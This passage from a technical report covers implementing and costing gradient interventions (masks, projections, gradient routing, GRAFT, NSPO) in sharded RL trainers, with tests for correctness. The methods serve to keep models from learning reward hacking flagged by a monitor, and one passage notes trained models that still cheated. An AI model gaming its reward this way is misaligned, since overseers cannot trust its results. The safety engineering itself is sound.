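PyTorch documents two other places for custom code. One is `set_custom_reduce_scatter`, which replaces the communication step. The replacement receives a GPU's full gradients for one group of parameters before they are combined with those from other GPUs, so this is the last point where code can treat one GPU's responses differently. If GPU 1 has a flagged microbatch and GPU 2 an unflagged one, each can apply its own mask before both join the same reduce-scatter. The gradients arrive in a flat tensor that lists all the values for the first GPU,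 then all the values for the second, and so on, so the mask needs the same order.

`set_all_reduce_hook` installs a function that runs after the reduce-scatter but before the result is added to `.grad`. The function receives one flat tensor containing the GPU's slices of the gradients for every weight in the group, and must edit this tensor in place. Like a tensor hook on one GPU, it receives only the newest contribution to the gradient. When a trainer replicates the sharded model across several sets of GPUs, the function runs after the all-reduce between those sets.

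Gradient synchronization determines how often these functions run. By default, FSDP2 runs a reduce-scatter after every backward pass, so an optimizer step with eight microbatches runs eight for each group. Kempner Institute's *Gradient utilities* reduces this to one by calling `set_requires_gradient_sync(False)` for the first seven microbatches. Each GPU then accumulates full-size gradients locally, which takes more memory. Because this sums the microbatches' gradients before any communication code runs, a mask in a custom reduce-scatter would apply equally to all eight.

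For gradient routing, the trainer can synchronize once for each treatment:

```
for each unflagged microbatch:
    backward pass, synchronizing only on the last one
unflagged = copy of .grad
set .grad to zero
for each flagged microbatch:
    backward pass, synchronizing only on the last one
.grad = unflagged + m * .grad
```

Both sums are slices of the whole batch's gradient, and the mask needs no further communication. GRAFT's split moments can use the same two sums.

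To save memory, some trainers compute the loss in chunks, running the output layer on one chunk of the response at a time. If `fully_shard` groups that layer with the final normalization, each chunk triggers its own reduce-scatter, and the group's hooks run once per chunk.

The `functional_call` version of a weight mask also has a problem if the developer gives an adapter its own `fully_shard` call, because the adapter's weights are still slices when `named_parameters()` collects them. Leaving the adapter in its layer's group avoids this, since FSDP2 assembles the group's weights before the layer runs.

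DeepSpeed has functions for reading and replacing gradients between the backward pass and the optimizer step. `safe_get_full_grad` assembles a complete gradient on every GPU, and `safe_set_full_grad` writes a changed one back. This works for any operation in the tables but requires assembling the whole matrix. A mask can instead use `safe_get_local_grad` and `safe_set_local_grad` on each GPU's own piece. DeepSpeed's *Add get and set APIs for the ZeRO-3 partitioned parameters* gives pruning as the reason for the local functions, since each process can then mask the part it holds.

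Even an edit in the right place can miss a copy of the gradient. DeepSpeed's *Fix* for offloading to the CPU describes a bug where changes made with `safe_set_local_grad` took effect, but DeepSpeed still computed the global norm from the old gradients. In an affected version, if a mask removed most of a gradient, norm clipping would still shrink the rest based on the norm from before the mask.

### Megatron's finalization step

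Megatron splits gradients in several ways at once, so it needs more than one kind of sum. The function `finalize_model_grads` carries these out after the last microbatch. According to NVIDIA's *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads*, it

- completes the reduction across data-parallel GPUs;
- adds the normalization weights' gradients across the tensor-parallel group, if those GPUs also divide the tokens among themselves;
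- adds the gradients of an embedding that the first and last pipeline stages share;
- scales the gradients by the number of tokens.

A dot product, threshold or conditional projection should run after `finalize_model_grads`, because the gradient sums in that function can change the result. The verl subclass that overrides `optimizer_step` runs late enough. Code that has to run earlier, such as a projection of full-size gradients before the reduce-scatter, can go in a wrapper around `finalize_model_grads`, which Megatron reads from the `finalize_model_grads_func` field of its configuration.

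With the distributed optimizer, a mask should touch only the part of each parameter that the GPU owns. Megatron keeps a map of these ranges:

```python
r = optimizer._get_model_param_range_map(p)["param"]
owned = p.main_grad.view(-1)[r.start:r.end]
owned.mul_(mask[p].view(-1)[r.start:r.end])
```

The code has to skip parameters that are stored entirely on other GPUs. If the first and last pipeline stages each hold a copy of a shared embedding, both copies need the same mask. Otherwise, the two optimizers make different updates and the copies no longer match.

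Megatron also has a version of fully sharded training. NVIDIA's *Megatron-FSDP* describes a reduce-scatter right after each unit's backward pass, with full-size gradients for about two units in memory at a time. A post-accumulate hook on each weight starts the reduce-scatter. A developer who adds another such hook to edit gradients has to check that it runs first, because an edit made after the reduce-scatter has read the gradient is too late.

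### How distributed Muon handles whole matrices

Developers who train large models with Muon have already had to reassemble split matrices, and their solutions would also work for decomposing gradients.

The simplest approach is to keep each matrix whole. NVIDIA's *Layer-wise distributed optimizer* assigns whole layers to different data-parallel GPUs. Each GPU computes the update for its layers from the complete summed gradient, and the GPUs then exchange the new weights. Adding a singular value decomposition or a two-sided projection to this update would need no further communication. The drawback is that some GPUs do more work than others, because layers differ in size and are assigned to the GPUs in turn. In NVIDIA's pretraining tests, switching from AdamW to Muon slowed the model's own computation by only about 2% for one model and 4% for another.

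Tensor parallelism still cuts the matrices that a layer's owner holds. NVIDIA offers three ways to run Newton–Schulz, the iterative loop that computes Muon's polar factor, on such blocks:

| Mode | Communication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | one all-gather, after which every GPU does all the work | exact |
| Distributed | one all-reduce in each iteration, commonly five in total | exact |
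| Blockwise | none | a separate polar factor for each block |

Blockwise mode can undo a projection. Suppose a matrix has two rows and one column, each GPU holds one row, and an output-side projection leaves the momentum along $(3,4)$. The polar factor of the whole matrix is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which is still in the permitted direction. Blockwise mode rescales each row separately and gives $(1,1)$, the same distortion that Adam causes. Blockwise mode preserves an input-side projection when the blocks consist of whole rows.

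For FSDP2, Microsoft's Dion code base, which includes Muon and several related optimizers, instead handles matrices in batches using an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends a different piece of data to every other GPU. With eight 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on 8 GPUs, each GPU starts with an eighth of every matrix. After the exchange, it holds one whole matrix and can process it while the others process theirs. In 32-bit numbers, each GPU receives 59 MB this way, compared with 470 MB if every GPU assembled all eight matrices. A second exchange can return the results as slices.

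The Dion optimizer computes a low-rank approximation of the matrix before processing it. It does this with power iteration, which finds a matrix's strongest directions through repeated multiplication. A projection method that needs only a few singular directions could also use power iteration instead of running a full decomposition.

Dion also has an option that can break some gradient interventions. When several copies of the model train in parallel, it can skip the all-reduce of full gradients and exchange only low-rank matrices during the optimizer step. Microsoft reports the same weight updates up to numerical precision, but `.grad` never contains the sum over the copies. A fixed projection still works, whereas a dot product or a conditional projection would use a different gradient on each copy. Setting `replicate_mesh_grad_sync=False` and letting FSDP2 sum the gradients before the optimizer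 step restores the normal behaviour.

Of the five optimizers in the code base, only the original Dion works with FSDP2 and tensor parallelism together, and the two methods must split a matrix along different dimensions.

### Deadlocks when GPUs do different work

A collective operation, such as an all-reduce, finishes only when every GPU in the group has joined it. Gradient routing can easily cause some GPUs not to join, because a monitor rarely flags the same number of responses on every GPU. Suppose GPU 1 has two flagged microbatches and GPU 2 has none. GPU 1 starts an extra forward pass and waits for GPU 2's slices of the weights, but GPU 2 has moved on to the optimizer step. Training hangs, with no error until a timeout. If GPU 2 happens to start another collective operation of the same type and size, the two operations may pair up and combine unrelated data, which can be worse than a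 hang.

One remedy is to agree on the number of passes in advance:

```python
n = torch.tensor(len(flagged), device=device)
dist.all_reduce(n, op=dist.ReduceOp.MAX)
for i in range(int(n)):
    if i < len(flagged):
        loss = policy_loss(flagged[i])
    else:
        loss = 0 * policy_loss(spare)      # joins in, adds nothing
    loss.backward()
```

The spare microbatch must have a finite loss, because multiplying an infinite loss by zero gives NaN. Dummy passes waste computation, so it is better to distribute the flagged responses evenly across the GPUs after scoring. A `detach()` mask in a mixed microbatch avoids the need for dummy passes, because every GPU runs the same passes regardless of which responses are flagged.

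Skipping a module causes a similar failure. If the code doesn't call the retain adapter on a GPU whose responses are all flagged, the adapter's weights get no gradient there, and that GPU's reduce-scatter no longer matches the others. Multiplying by a mask of zeros is safer than an `if` statement because it still produces a gradient of zeros. Recent versions of FSDP2 also have `set_reduce_scatter_unused_params`, which PyTorch describes as filling in zero gradients for weights that received none.

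Decisions about the optimizer step have to be the same on all GPUs too. *FSDP2/MoE core training stability fixes* (ashutoshuiuc, 2026) proposes changes to SkyRL, an open-source RL trainer, to fix two causes of deadlock. The trainer skipped `optimizer.step()` when the gradient norm was infinite or undefined, and ran an all-reduce on its metrics while FSDP2 was still reducing gradients. The proposed version always takes the step, first setting the gradients to `None` if their norm is invalid, and collects the metrics after the last microbatch.

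Code that logs the size of a projected gradient or the overlap between two gradients should also wait for the last microbatch and run on every GPU. Logging code often runs only on the main process, but calling `safe_get_full_grad` only there makes training hang, according to DeepSpeed's documentation.

### Averaging twice

FSDP2 averages gradients over the GPUs by default, which is correct if each GPU's loss is a mean over the same number of tokens. Trainers that use DAPO's averaging instead divide by the token count of the whole batch, so the GPUs' gradients must be summed. Leaving the default on makes the gradient eight times too small in a run on 8 GPUs.

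Together AI calls `set_gradient_divide_factor(1.0)` to sum gradients across GPUs instead of averaging them. Other trainers keep the average and multiply the loss by the number of GPUs. Using both methods on eight GPUs makes the gradient eight times too large.

The error may not affect an ordinary run much, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor. It matters more when the trainer adds an auxiliary gradient. For example, the policy loss might divide by the whole batch's token count, while a supervised loss takes a mean on each GPU. On 8 GPUs with the default average, the supervised gradient has the intended size, but the policy gradient is eight times too small. The effective auxiliary weight is then $8\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, and it changes with the number of GPUs. Norm clipping also becomes looser, because a limit of 0.2 acts like a limit of 1.6.

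Expert weights may need a different divisor because they belong to a different group of GPUs. Together AI keeps their divide factor equal to the size of the expert-parallel group. A loop that sets the factor to 1 on every module would make the expert gradients too large relative to the other gradients, so they would dominate any dot product over the whole model.

In xorl's server mode, a client may request any number of backward passes before an optimizer step, so the server accumulates undivided gradients and divides them by the total token count just before clipping. A threshold on the gradient's size is meaningful only after that division.

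### Masks saved in the wrong layout

A mask has to be rearranged to match its weights whenever their layout changes. Mismatched shapes raise an error, but two flat buffers can have the same length and store the weights in a different order. If a developer saves a mask as a flat buffer and later changes the bucket size or unfreezes another layer, the mask may still fit but block gradients for the wrong weights.

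NVIDIA describes a Megatron checkpoint format, `dp_reshardable`, that stores optimizer state in the order of the internal buckets and allows only the number of data-parallel GPUs to change between saving and loading. The `fully_reshardable` format instead stores one tensor per parameter, in the parameter's own shape. Masks and projection bases are safest stored this way, under the parameter's name, with each GPU taking its own slice after loading.

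Parameter shapes also differ between libraries. Hugging Face checkpoints often store the query, key and value matrices separately, whereas Megatron merges them into one matrix and interleaves their rows by attention group. A mask made for the first layout needs the same conversion as the weights. The easiest way is to put the mask's zeros and ones into a checkpoint in place of the weights and run the usual conversion script, which works because the script only reorders, joins and splits matrices. This doesn't work for a projection basis, which has a different shape from the weights. An input-side basis needs no conversion here, because merging the three matrices leaves their inputs unchanged, but the rows of an output-side basis must be rearranged to match the new order of the outputs.

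## Compute, memory and time costs

A gradient mask adds almost no arithmetic to a training step, while a second gradient doubles the arithmetic of the update. Methods that add more arithmetic don't always add more time. Gradient regularization, which computes a second gradient, added about 1% to the reported step time in one experiment, while NSPO, which adds one projection per weight matrix, added 4.5% and 8.4% in two others. A slower update has a smaller relative effect on step time when sampling takes most of the step. Projectors and extra gradients also take up GPU memory.

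### Arithmetic per training step

A forward and backward pass over $T$ tokens takes about $6NT$ operations in a dense model with $N$ parameters, according to a common rule of thumb that *MuonBP* (Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues, 2026) uses. For one weight matrix with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs, that is $6mnT$. The forward pass, the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its weights each take a third of these operations. $T$ is the total number of tokens in an optimizer step, across all responses and GPUs.

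An input-side projection multiplies the $m\times n$ gradient by an $n\times n$ matrix $P$, which takes $2mn^2$ operations. As a share of the layer's training arithmetic, this is

$$\frac{2mn^2}{6mnT}=\frac{n}{3T}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and a million tokens per step, the projection adds 0.14% to the layer's forward and backward compute. Projecting after every microbatch of 4,096 tokens instead adds 33% and produces the same gradient, because a fixed projection is linear.

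The same method gives the cost of other operations. The last column assumes a square matrix with 4,096 inputs and a million tokens per step:

| Operation | Operations per matrix | Share of training arithmetic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrywise mask | $mn$ | $1/(6T)$ | 0.00002% |
| Adam's update | $4mn$ | $2/(3T)$ | 0.00007% |
| Projection through a basis of $K$ directions | $4mnK$ | $2K/(3T)$ | 0.0007% for $K=10$ |
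| Input-side projection with a stored $P$ | $2mn^2$ | $n/(3T)$ | 0.14% |
| Muon's orthogonalization, five iterations | about $30n^3$ | $5n/T$ | 2.0% |
| Second gradient on the same tokens | $6mnT$ | 1 | 100% |

Computing $(GU)U^{\top}$ takes fewer operations than computing $GP$ if $U$ keeps fewer than half of the directions, but up to twice as many if $U$ keeps nearly all of them. In that case, subtracting the components of $G$ along the few removed directions takes fewer operations.

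Duplicated work commonly reduces the number of tokens per projection. If 64 GPUs share a million tokens and each projects its own full-size gradient, every GPU does the whole projection for only 15,600 tokens, and the projection's share of compute rises from 0.14% to 8.7%. The GPUs can avoid this by each projecting a different slice of the summed gradient.

The second is a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, a test case in *Gram Newton-Schulz* that has 384 experts per layer. If each token is routed to eight of them, each expert receives only about 21,000 tokens in a million-token step. Projecting the gradient of an expert matrix with 7,168 inputs then adds 11% to that matrix's training arithmetic. Subtracting 100 directions from the gradient instead would add 0.3%.

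The `detach()` version of a weight mask evaluates the layer twice, which raises the layer's arithmetic from $6mnT$ to $10mnT$, or by 67%. The increase hardly matters for a small adapter, but for full weight matrices, sorting the responses into separate microbatches takes much less compute.

The compute that auxiliary gradients add depends mainly on how many extra tokens they process. A supervised loss on 100,000 tokens adds 10% to the compute of a million-token step. At 500 tokens each, OGPSA's 400 reference examples would contain 200,000 tokens, so recomputing their gradients every five steps would add 4% on average. Comparing the gradients of two rewards on the same responses adds 67% if both backward passes reuse one forward pass, and 100% if they don't. Gradient regularization can't reuse the forward pass, because its second gradient is computed at different weights.

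### Is NSPO's projection negligible?

Niu and colleagues argue that projection takes little compute relative to the forward and backward passes, because training sequences are usually much longer than a layer is wide. They compare projection compute that grows as $d^3$, where $d$ is the width, with forward and backward compute of $n^2d+nd^2$, where $n$ here is the sequence length. But they trained with a maximum length of 512 tokens, and Llama3-8B's layers are at least 4,096 wide. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the projection would take 2.7 times as much arithmetic as training the layer on a single 512-token response.

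The conclusion is sounder than the argument for it, because NSPO projects the gradient of a whole batch. In Llama3-8B's 32 layers, most matrices have 4,096 inputs, but the MLP output matrices have 14,336. Projecting the gradients of all these matrices takes about 96 trillion operations, which is 0.23% of the training arithmetic for a million tokens and 1.7% for 256 responses of 512 tokens.

Niu and colleagues also measured the cost, in time per step and peak GPU memory:

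| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the KL term | 81.2 s, 68.7 GB | 94.3 s, 69.0 GB |
| NSPO | 84.8 s, 72.1 GB | 102.3 s, 72.1 GB |
| GRPO with the KL term | 108.5 s, 70.5 GB | 128.9 s, 68.7 GB |

NSPO took 4.5% longer than GRPO without the KL term for Llama and 8.4% longer for Qwen. It was more than 20% faster than GRPO with the KL term, which needs an extra forward pass through the reference model. The second comparison matters only to developers who would otherwise use a KL penalty, which many recent recipes omit.

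At its peak speed, an A800, the type of GPU that Niu and colleagues used, could do the 96 trillion operations in 16-bit precision in about 0.3 seconds, a small part of the extra 3.7 seconds for Llama. Much of the remaining time probably goes to moving projectors from the CPU and, if the code projects in 32-bit precision, to slower arithmetic. Low-precision training would further increase the projection's share of training time, because it speeds up the forward and backward passes but not the projection.

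### Memory for projectors and second gradients

According to NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer*, Megatron needs 18 bytes per parameter when it stores weights in BF16 and gradients in 32-bit numbers. The weight takes 2 bytes, the gradient 4, and the optimizer's master copy and two moments 12. The distributed optimizer divides the last 12 among $d$ data-parallel GPUs, which leaves

$$6+\frac{12}{d}\ \text{bytes per parameter}$$

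on each GPU. Activations saved for the backward pass come on top of this.

A second full-size gradient adds 4 bytes per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, this raises total memory use from 60 to 92 gigabytes per GPU, too much for an 80-gigabyte card. If each GPU keeps only its slice of the second gradient, the total is 64 gigabytes. To do this, the trainer completes the first reduce-scatter, copies each GPU's slice and reuses the full-size buffer for the second gradient.

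The figures are similar for a trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs. If tensor and pipeline parallelism divide the model among 128 GPUs, with eight such groups working in parallel, each GPU holds about 7.8 billion parameters. A second full-size gradient would take 31 gigabytes per GPU, while a slice would take about 4 gigabytes.

OGPSA needs a slice of this size for each reference gradient, plus room for the gradient it is computing. The pseudocode from Ackermann and colleagues keeps two accumulated gradients and two sets of weights. A version that uses less memory can accumulate the second gradient in `.grad` and restore the original weights from the optimizer's master copy, so only the first gradient needs an extra buffer.

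NSPO's projectors are a larger burden, because their size grows with the square of the number of inputs. The query, key and value matrices receive the same input and can share a projector, as can the first two MLP matrices. Each layer of Llama3-8B then needs three projectors of 4,096 by 4,096 and one of 14,336 by 14,336:

| Projector | Entries per layer | 32 layers, in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
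| Three with 4,096 inputs | 50 million | 6.4 GB |
| MLP output matrix, 14,336 inputs | 206 million | 26.3 GB |
| Total | 256 million | 32.8 GB |

The projectors have about 8.2 billion entries, slightly more than the model has parameters. Row sharding does not automatically reduce the memory they take up on each GPU, because every GPU still needs each full $P$.

Niu and colleagues therefore keep the projectors in CPU memory and load them one layer at a time. One layer's projectors take about 1 gigabyte, but measured peak memory rose by 3.1 to 3.3 gigabytes, so temporary copies may account for the rest. Loading all the projectors at 25 gigabytes per second adds 1.3 seconds to each optimizer step, however few tokens the step contains. Freezing the MLP output matrices would save most of the memory, but then safety training could not change them.

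The choice of projector matters more in mixture-of-experts models. In Kimi K2, a separate projector for each expert's 7,168-wide input would require 1.2 trillion entries in total, more than the model's 1.1 trillion parameters. Sharing one projector among all the experts in a layer reduces this to 51 million entries per layer, but each expert's updates must then protect the general-text inputs of every expert in the layer, which leaves less room to learn.

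### GRAFT's adapters

Methods that train adapters avoid most of these memory costs, because the frozen weights need no gradients or moments. The two GRAFT adapters that Ward and colleagues trained were small in every model:

| Model | Neurons per adapter in each layer | Parameters in both adapters | Share of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 16 | 1.66 million | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 56.6 million | 0.7% |
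| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 125.8 million | 0.4% |

GRAFT's split moments require a second gradient, but only for the adapters. For Qwen3-8B, this gradient takes 226 megabytes. The adapters' complete training state takes about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the frozen model. Freezing the base model removes nearly all the weight-gradient arithmetic, so an update takes roughly two thirds as much computation as in full training.

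Ward and colleagues report that updating on one response takes about the same resources as ordinary adapter training with the same number of parameters. They expect the overhead of separate passes for flagged, unflagged and anchor responses to approach zero in large runs, where each microbatch holds only a few responses anyway. Their 8-billion-parameter runs took two to four hours each on a single H200 GPU.

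The anchor prompts need their own responses, which adds sampling. The 8-billion-parameter run sampled 64 anchor responses for every 1,024 target responses, an increase of 6%. In the small runs, the increase was 25%. A developer can keep the total fixed by sampling fewer target responses, but then the model trains less on the target task.

### When sampling takes most of the step

If sampling takes $s$ seconds, the update takes $u$ seconds and an intervention makes the update $f$ times as long, a system that does both on the same GPUs slows down by

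$$\frac{(f-1)\,u}{s+u}.$$

Ackermann and colleagues timed gradient regularization on eight GH200 GPUs while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. Regularization lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The whole step grew by only 1.2%, from 7.46 to 7.55 seconds, because generating responses took 7.4 seconds on average.

The 60 milliseconds look too short for a complete update. At peak speed, eight GH200s could do about 0.47 quadrillion operations in that time, enough to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on roughly 53,000 tokens. With a batch of 1,024 responses, that is about 50 tokens per response. Step-by-step solutions to competition problems are much longer, so the timing may cover only one microbatch.

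A rough correction raises the estimated increase in step time from 1.2% to 20%. It assumes that responses average 400 tokens, the trainer reaches 40% of peak speed and the 7.4 seconds cover the whole batch. The ordinary update then takes about 1.2 seconds, and an update 2.5 times as long raises the step from 8.6 to 10.3 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues also point out that regularization can make up for the time it adds by making a smaller judge good enough. Training a 0.5-billion-parameter model took 84 minutes with regularization and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and 88 minutes without regularization and with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs reached similar accuracy, so this is a fair comparison of the two setups, but it does not show how much time regularization itself adds, because the judge changed too.

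### Separate GPUs for sampling and training

Large systems often run sampling and training at the same time on different GPUs. A step then takes as long as the slower side, or $\max(s,\,fu)$. If the trainers had been waiting for the samplers, a longer update can use that idle time without lengthening the step. But idle GPUs are expensive, so developers try to make both sides take equally long, and any slowdown in the trainer then lengthens every step.

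A developer can restore the balance by giving the trainer more GPUs. The intervention's overhead is then its share of all GPU time, which depends on how efficiently sampling and training run. For each token, sampling takes about $2N$ operations, recomputing the log-probability another $2N$ and training $6N$. *Gram Newton-Schulz* treats 35% to 45% of peak speed as typical for training large mixture-of-experts models. Sampling is much less efficient because the model generates each response one token at a time and spends much of that time reading weights and cached values from memory.

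The next table assumes that the trainer runs at 40% of peak speed and tries three efficiencies for the sampler. GPU time is in arbitrary units per token:

| Sampler's efficiency | Sampling | Recomputing log-probabilities | Training | Extra GPU time if training takes 2 times as long | Extra if 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 5 | 15 | 13% | 19% |
| 5% | 40 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 38% |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 38% | 56% |

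Without extra GPUs, the delay is worse. If both sides were equally busy before, doubling the training time raises the trainer's work from 20 to 35 units and makes every step 75% longer. The second pass adds no delay only if the trainers were already idle at least 43% of the time.

Gradient regularization therefore increases training time by a larger percentage when better software speeds up sampling, and by a smaller percentage when training involves long waits for tools or graders. In PPO, the percentage is also smaller if only the policy needs a second gradient, because training the value model adds to the baseline time.

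These percentages are extrapolations from assumed efficiencies. Ackermann et al., Niu et al. and Ward et al. all used eight GPUs or fewer per run, so their timings can't confirm the figures for a large system. Anyone planning a run of that size should replace the assumed values with sampling and training times from its logs.

### What developers already pay for Muon

Developers of large models accept some optimizer overhead when they use Muon. Khaled and colleagues report that it lowers training throughput by 5% to 10% compared with Adam when several GPUs share each matrix, and by 8% to 10% for an 8-billion-parameter model. They attribute the loss to the extra communication needed to assemble whole matrices.

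*Gram Newton-Schulz* puts Muon's orthogonalization at between 2% and 17% of training time. Both figures are estimates that combine GPU benchmarks with assumptions about the rest of the step:

| | Kimi K2, pretraining | Llama3-70B, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 67 million | 131,072 |
| GPUs assumed | 2,048 | 32 |
| Orthogonalization time that other work does not hide | 0.315 s | 0.897 s |
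| Forward and backward passes | 14 to 18 s | 4.35 s |
| Share of training time | about 2% | 17% |

The article also gives a total of 250 milliseconds for the Llama case, which would reduce the share to 5%. That total can't be right, because computation on the stated matrices takes at least 500 milliseconds at the GPU's peak speed.

Much of the difference comes from the number of tokens per step, as with projections. The optimizer does the same work per step regardless of batch size, and RL batches are much smaller than pretraining batches, so an overhead that is negligible in pretraining may be noticeable in RL.

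For Llama3-8B, Muon's orthogonalization takes about seven times as many operations as NSPO's projection. A project with enough compute for Muon probably has enough for the projection, provided that the projection runs at a similar precision and the projectors fit in memory. Under row sharding, NSPO also avoids the communication that slows Muon down.

However, Muon makes up for its overhead by reaching a given loss in fewer steps. A mask or projection meant to prevent reward hacking may not reduce the number of steps, so developers might not accept the same slowdown for it. They are working to reduce even Muon's overhead. *Gram Newton-Schulz* cuts the orthogonalization time by 40% to 50%. In *Dion3*, Amsel, Zhang and colleagues report optimizer steps up to six times faster than Muon's, partly because their method orthogonalizes only some of the momentum matrix's rows at each step.

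MuonBP (Khaled et al.) orthogonalizes each GPU's block of a matrix separately and the whole matrix only periodically. With a full orthogonalization every fifth step, it matched Muon's training quality and cut the optimizer's communication by a factor of five. A fixed projection could use a similar schedule by projecting the total weight change every few steps. This would require a copy of the original weights, and the weight change could leave the permitted subspace between projections. Nobody appears to have tested this schedule in RL.

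### Cheap, moderate and prohibitive interventions

Muon's 10% overhead is a reasonable upper limit for calling an intervention light. In the table, moderate interventions add more than that or need another model-sized gradient, but a well-funded team could still afford them. Prohibitive ones multiply the training compute or need terabytes of extra memory.

| Cost | Intervention | Measured | Extrapolated |
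|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Token masks and fixed parameter masks | no timing | less than 0.0001% of training arithmetic |
| Cheap | TDGA at rank 10 | no timing | 0.0007% of training arithmetic at a million tokens |
| Cheap | NSPO, once per step | steps 4.5% and 8.4% longer, about 3 GB more memory | 0.23% of training arithmetic at a million tokens, but up to 11% for expert matrices |
| Cheap | GRAFT | about the same cost per response as ordinary adapter training | 6% more responses at the 8-billion-parameter run's settings |
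| Moderate | OGPSA, refreshed every five steps | no timing in RL | 4% more training arithmetic, 4 bytes per parameter for each reference gradient |
| Moderate | Comparing the gradients of two rewards | no timing | 67% to 100% more training arithmetic, 4 bytes per parameter |
| Moderate | Gradient regularization | update 2.5 times as long | 13% to 56% more GPU time, 4 bytes per parameter |
| Prohibitive | Projecting each response's gradient separately | no timing | 2.7 times the training arithmetic for 512-token responses |
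| Prohibitive | Storing each response's gradient | no timing | 16 TB for 512 responses and 8 billion parameters |
| Prohibitive | A separate input projector for every expert in Kimi K2 | no timing | 4.7 TB |

Total compute and training time depend on how many steps a method needs, as well as on the compute and time each step takes. Reference resets add little to each step, but Ackermann and colleagues note that they require many more steps than explicit regularization, and each of those steps includes sampling. Ward and colleagues found that GRAFT usually reached its final reward in about as many steps as ordinary RL. In some of their small runs, however, the deployed model's cheating declined only after the reward had levelled off, so stopping at that point would have saved compute but left a model that still cheated.

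## Testing an implementation and comparing it with simpler remedies

Many of the mistakes described so far raise no error, and the reward can still go up when a hook never fires or a gradient is averaged twice. An implementation therefore needs numerical tests before the first long run. Once it passes them, the method still has to perform better than simpler remedies.

### Tests on a stored batch

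Two RL runs diverge as soon as one sampled token differs, so the tests should leave out sampling. The developer saves one batch with its tokens, advantages, log-probabilities and monitor flags, and runs every test on this batch, starting from the same weights. To expose most averaging errors and deadlocks, the batch should contain responses of very different lengths, fill at least two microbatches per GPU and put all the flagged responses on one GPU.

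The first test uses a tiny model in 64-bit arithmetic. A short script runs a separate backward pass for each response, applies the intended operation $T_i$ to each gradient and adds up the results. The trainer's $g'$ should match this sum.

The second test compares a sharded step with a single-GPU step, using a few layers of the real model in 32-bit numbers. After assembling the sharded gradient, the developer computes for each weight matrix

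$$e=\frac{\|g'_{\text{sharded}}-g'_{\text{single}}\|}{\|g'_{\text{single}}\|}.$$

$e$ is 7 if the sharded gradient is eight times too large and 0.875 if it is eight times too small. On eight GPUs, either value suggests a wrong divisor. A single error for the whole model is less useful than one for each matrix, because one badly wrong matrix may hardly change the overall error.

Plain SGD is better for this test than Adam, whose first step moves most weights by about $\eta$ whatever the size of their gradient. If rounding makes a near-zero gradient entry slightly positive in one run and slightly negative in the other, Adam can move that weight in opposite directions, so the weights differ even though the gradients match to within rounding error.

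The third test checks that the optimizer step does not change blocked weights, since momentum and weight decay can move a weight even when its gradient is zero. Adam has no accumulated momentum at the first step, so the developer should take several unmasked steps with weight decay on, then switch on the mask and take one more. The developer should compare the optimizer's 32-bit master weights before and after that last step, because rounding to BF16 can hide a small change.

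The same code can measure how much of the weight change lies in forbidden directions:

```python
before = {n: master(p).clone() for n, p in model.named_parameters()}
optimizer.step()
for n, p in model.named_parameters():
    change = master(p) - before[n]
    if n in blocked:                       # entries that must not move
        assert (change[blocked[n]] == 0).all()
    if n in bases:                         # permitted input directions
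        U = bases[n]
        outside = change - (change @ U) @ U.T
        print(n, (outside.norm() / change.norm()) ** 2)
```

Here `master` returns the full 32-bit weight, assembled from all GPUs. If a projection removes 96 of 4,096 input directions, a change spread evenly over all directions would have 2.3% of its squared length in those 96, so a printed share of 2% means the projection has almost no effect.

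Gradient routing needs a different test, because the retain adapter should still update on a batch that contains flagged responses. The developer replaces the tokens in the flagged responses with other tokens, keeping the responses' lengths and all the advantages fixed, and repeats the training step. The retain adapter's routed gradient and first moment should stay the same. With GRAFT's split moments, the adapter's second moment and the size of its update should change.

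### Settings that should do nothing

Every intervention has a setting that should reproduce the unmodified trainer:

| Intervention | Setting | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | all factors 1 | the ordinary gradient |
| Projection | $U$ is the identity matrix | the ordinary gradient |
| Auxiliary gradient | $\alpha=0$ | the policy gradient alone |
| Gradient regularization | $\gamma=0$ | the ordinary gradient, after final norm clipping |
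| GRAFT | no target responses | ordinary GRPO on the retain adapter |

Ward and colleagues note the last of these identities. The anchor prompts in their toy tasks carry a penalty, so removing the target responses reduces the method to ordinary GRPO with a reward penalty.

When a batch has target responses but no flags, GRAFT's retain adapter should match ordinary AdamW but its forget adapter should not, so a test that requires both to match would fail on correct code. The forget adapter differs because the gradient in its first moment is divided by the number of all responses, while the gradient in its second moment is divided by the number of target responses only. The 8-billion-parameter run used 256 target and 16 anchor responses per optimizer step, so the forget adapter's steps should be 256/272, or 94%, of the ordinary size.

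A test in which the intervention should have no effect also passes if the intervention never runs, for example because a fused kernel skips the hook. It needs a second test alongside it, in which the mask blocks all gradients, to check that no weights change.

### Realistic tolerances

Rounding a number to 32 bits changes it by at most 0.000006%, and rounding it to BF16 by up to 0.4%. In GRPO, these errors become larger relative to the total gradient because positive and negative advantages nearly cancel, leaving a small sum of large terms. The order of addition also affects rounding, and some attention kernels add contributions in whatever order the GPU's threads finish, so the same step can give slightly different gradients each time.

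`torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use repeatable versions of its operations, or raise an error where none exists. It cannot make eight GPUs add numbers in the same order as one. If a trainer allows TF32, a format that rounds the inputs of 32-bit matrix multiplications to about three significant digits, TF32 should be off for these tests.

The unmodified trainer provides the best tolerance. The developer runs its step several times on the stored batch, on one GPU and on eight, and records how much the gradients differ. The modified trainer should differ by no more than a few times that amount. The values below are rough starting points:

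| Comparison | Relative error to expect |
|---|---|
| Tiny model in 64-bit numbers against the script | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Do-nothing mask, same GPU, repeatable kernels | 0 |
| One GPU against eight, 32-bit | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
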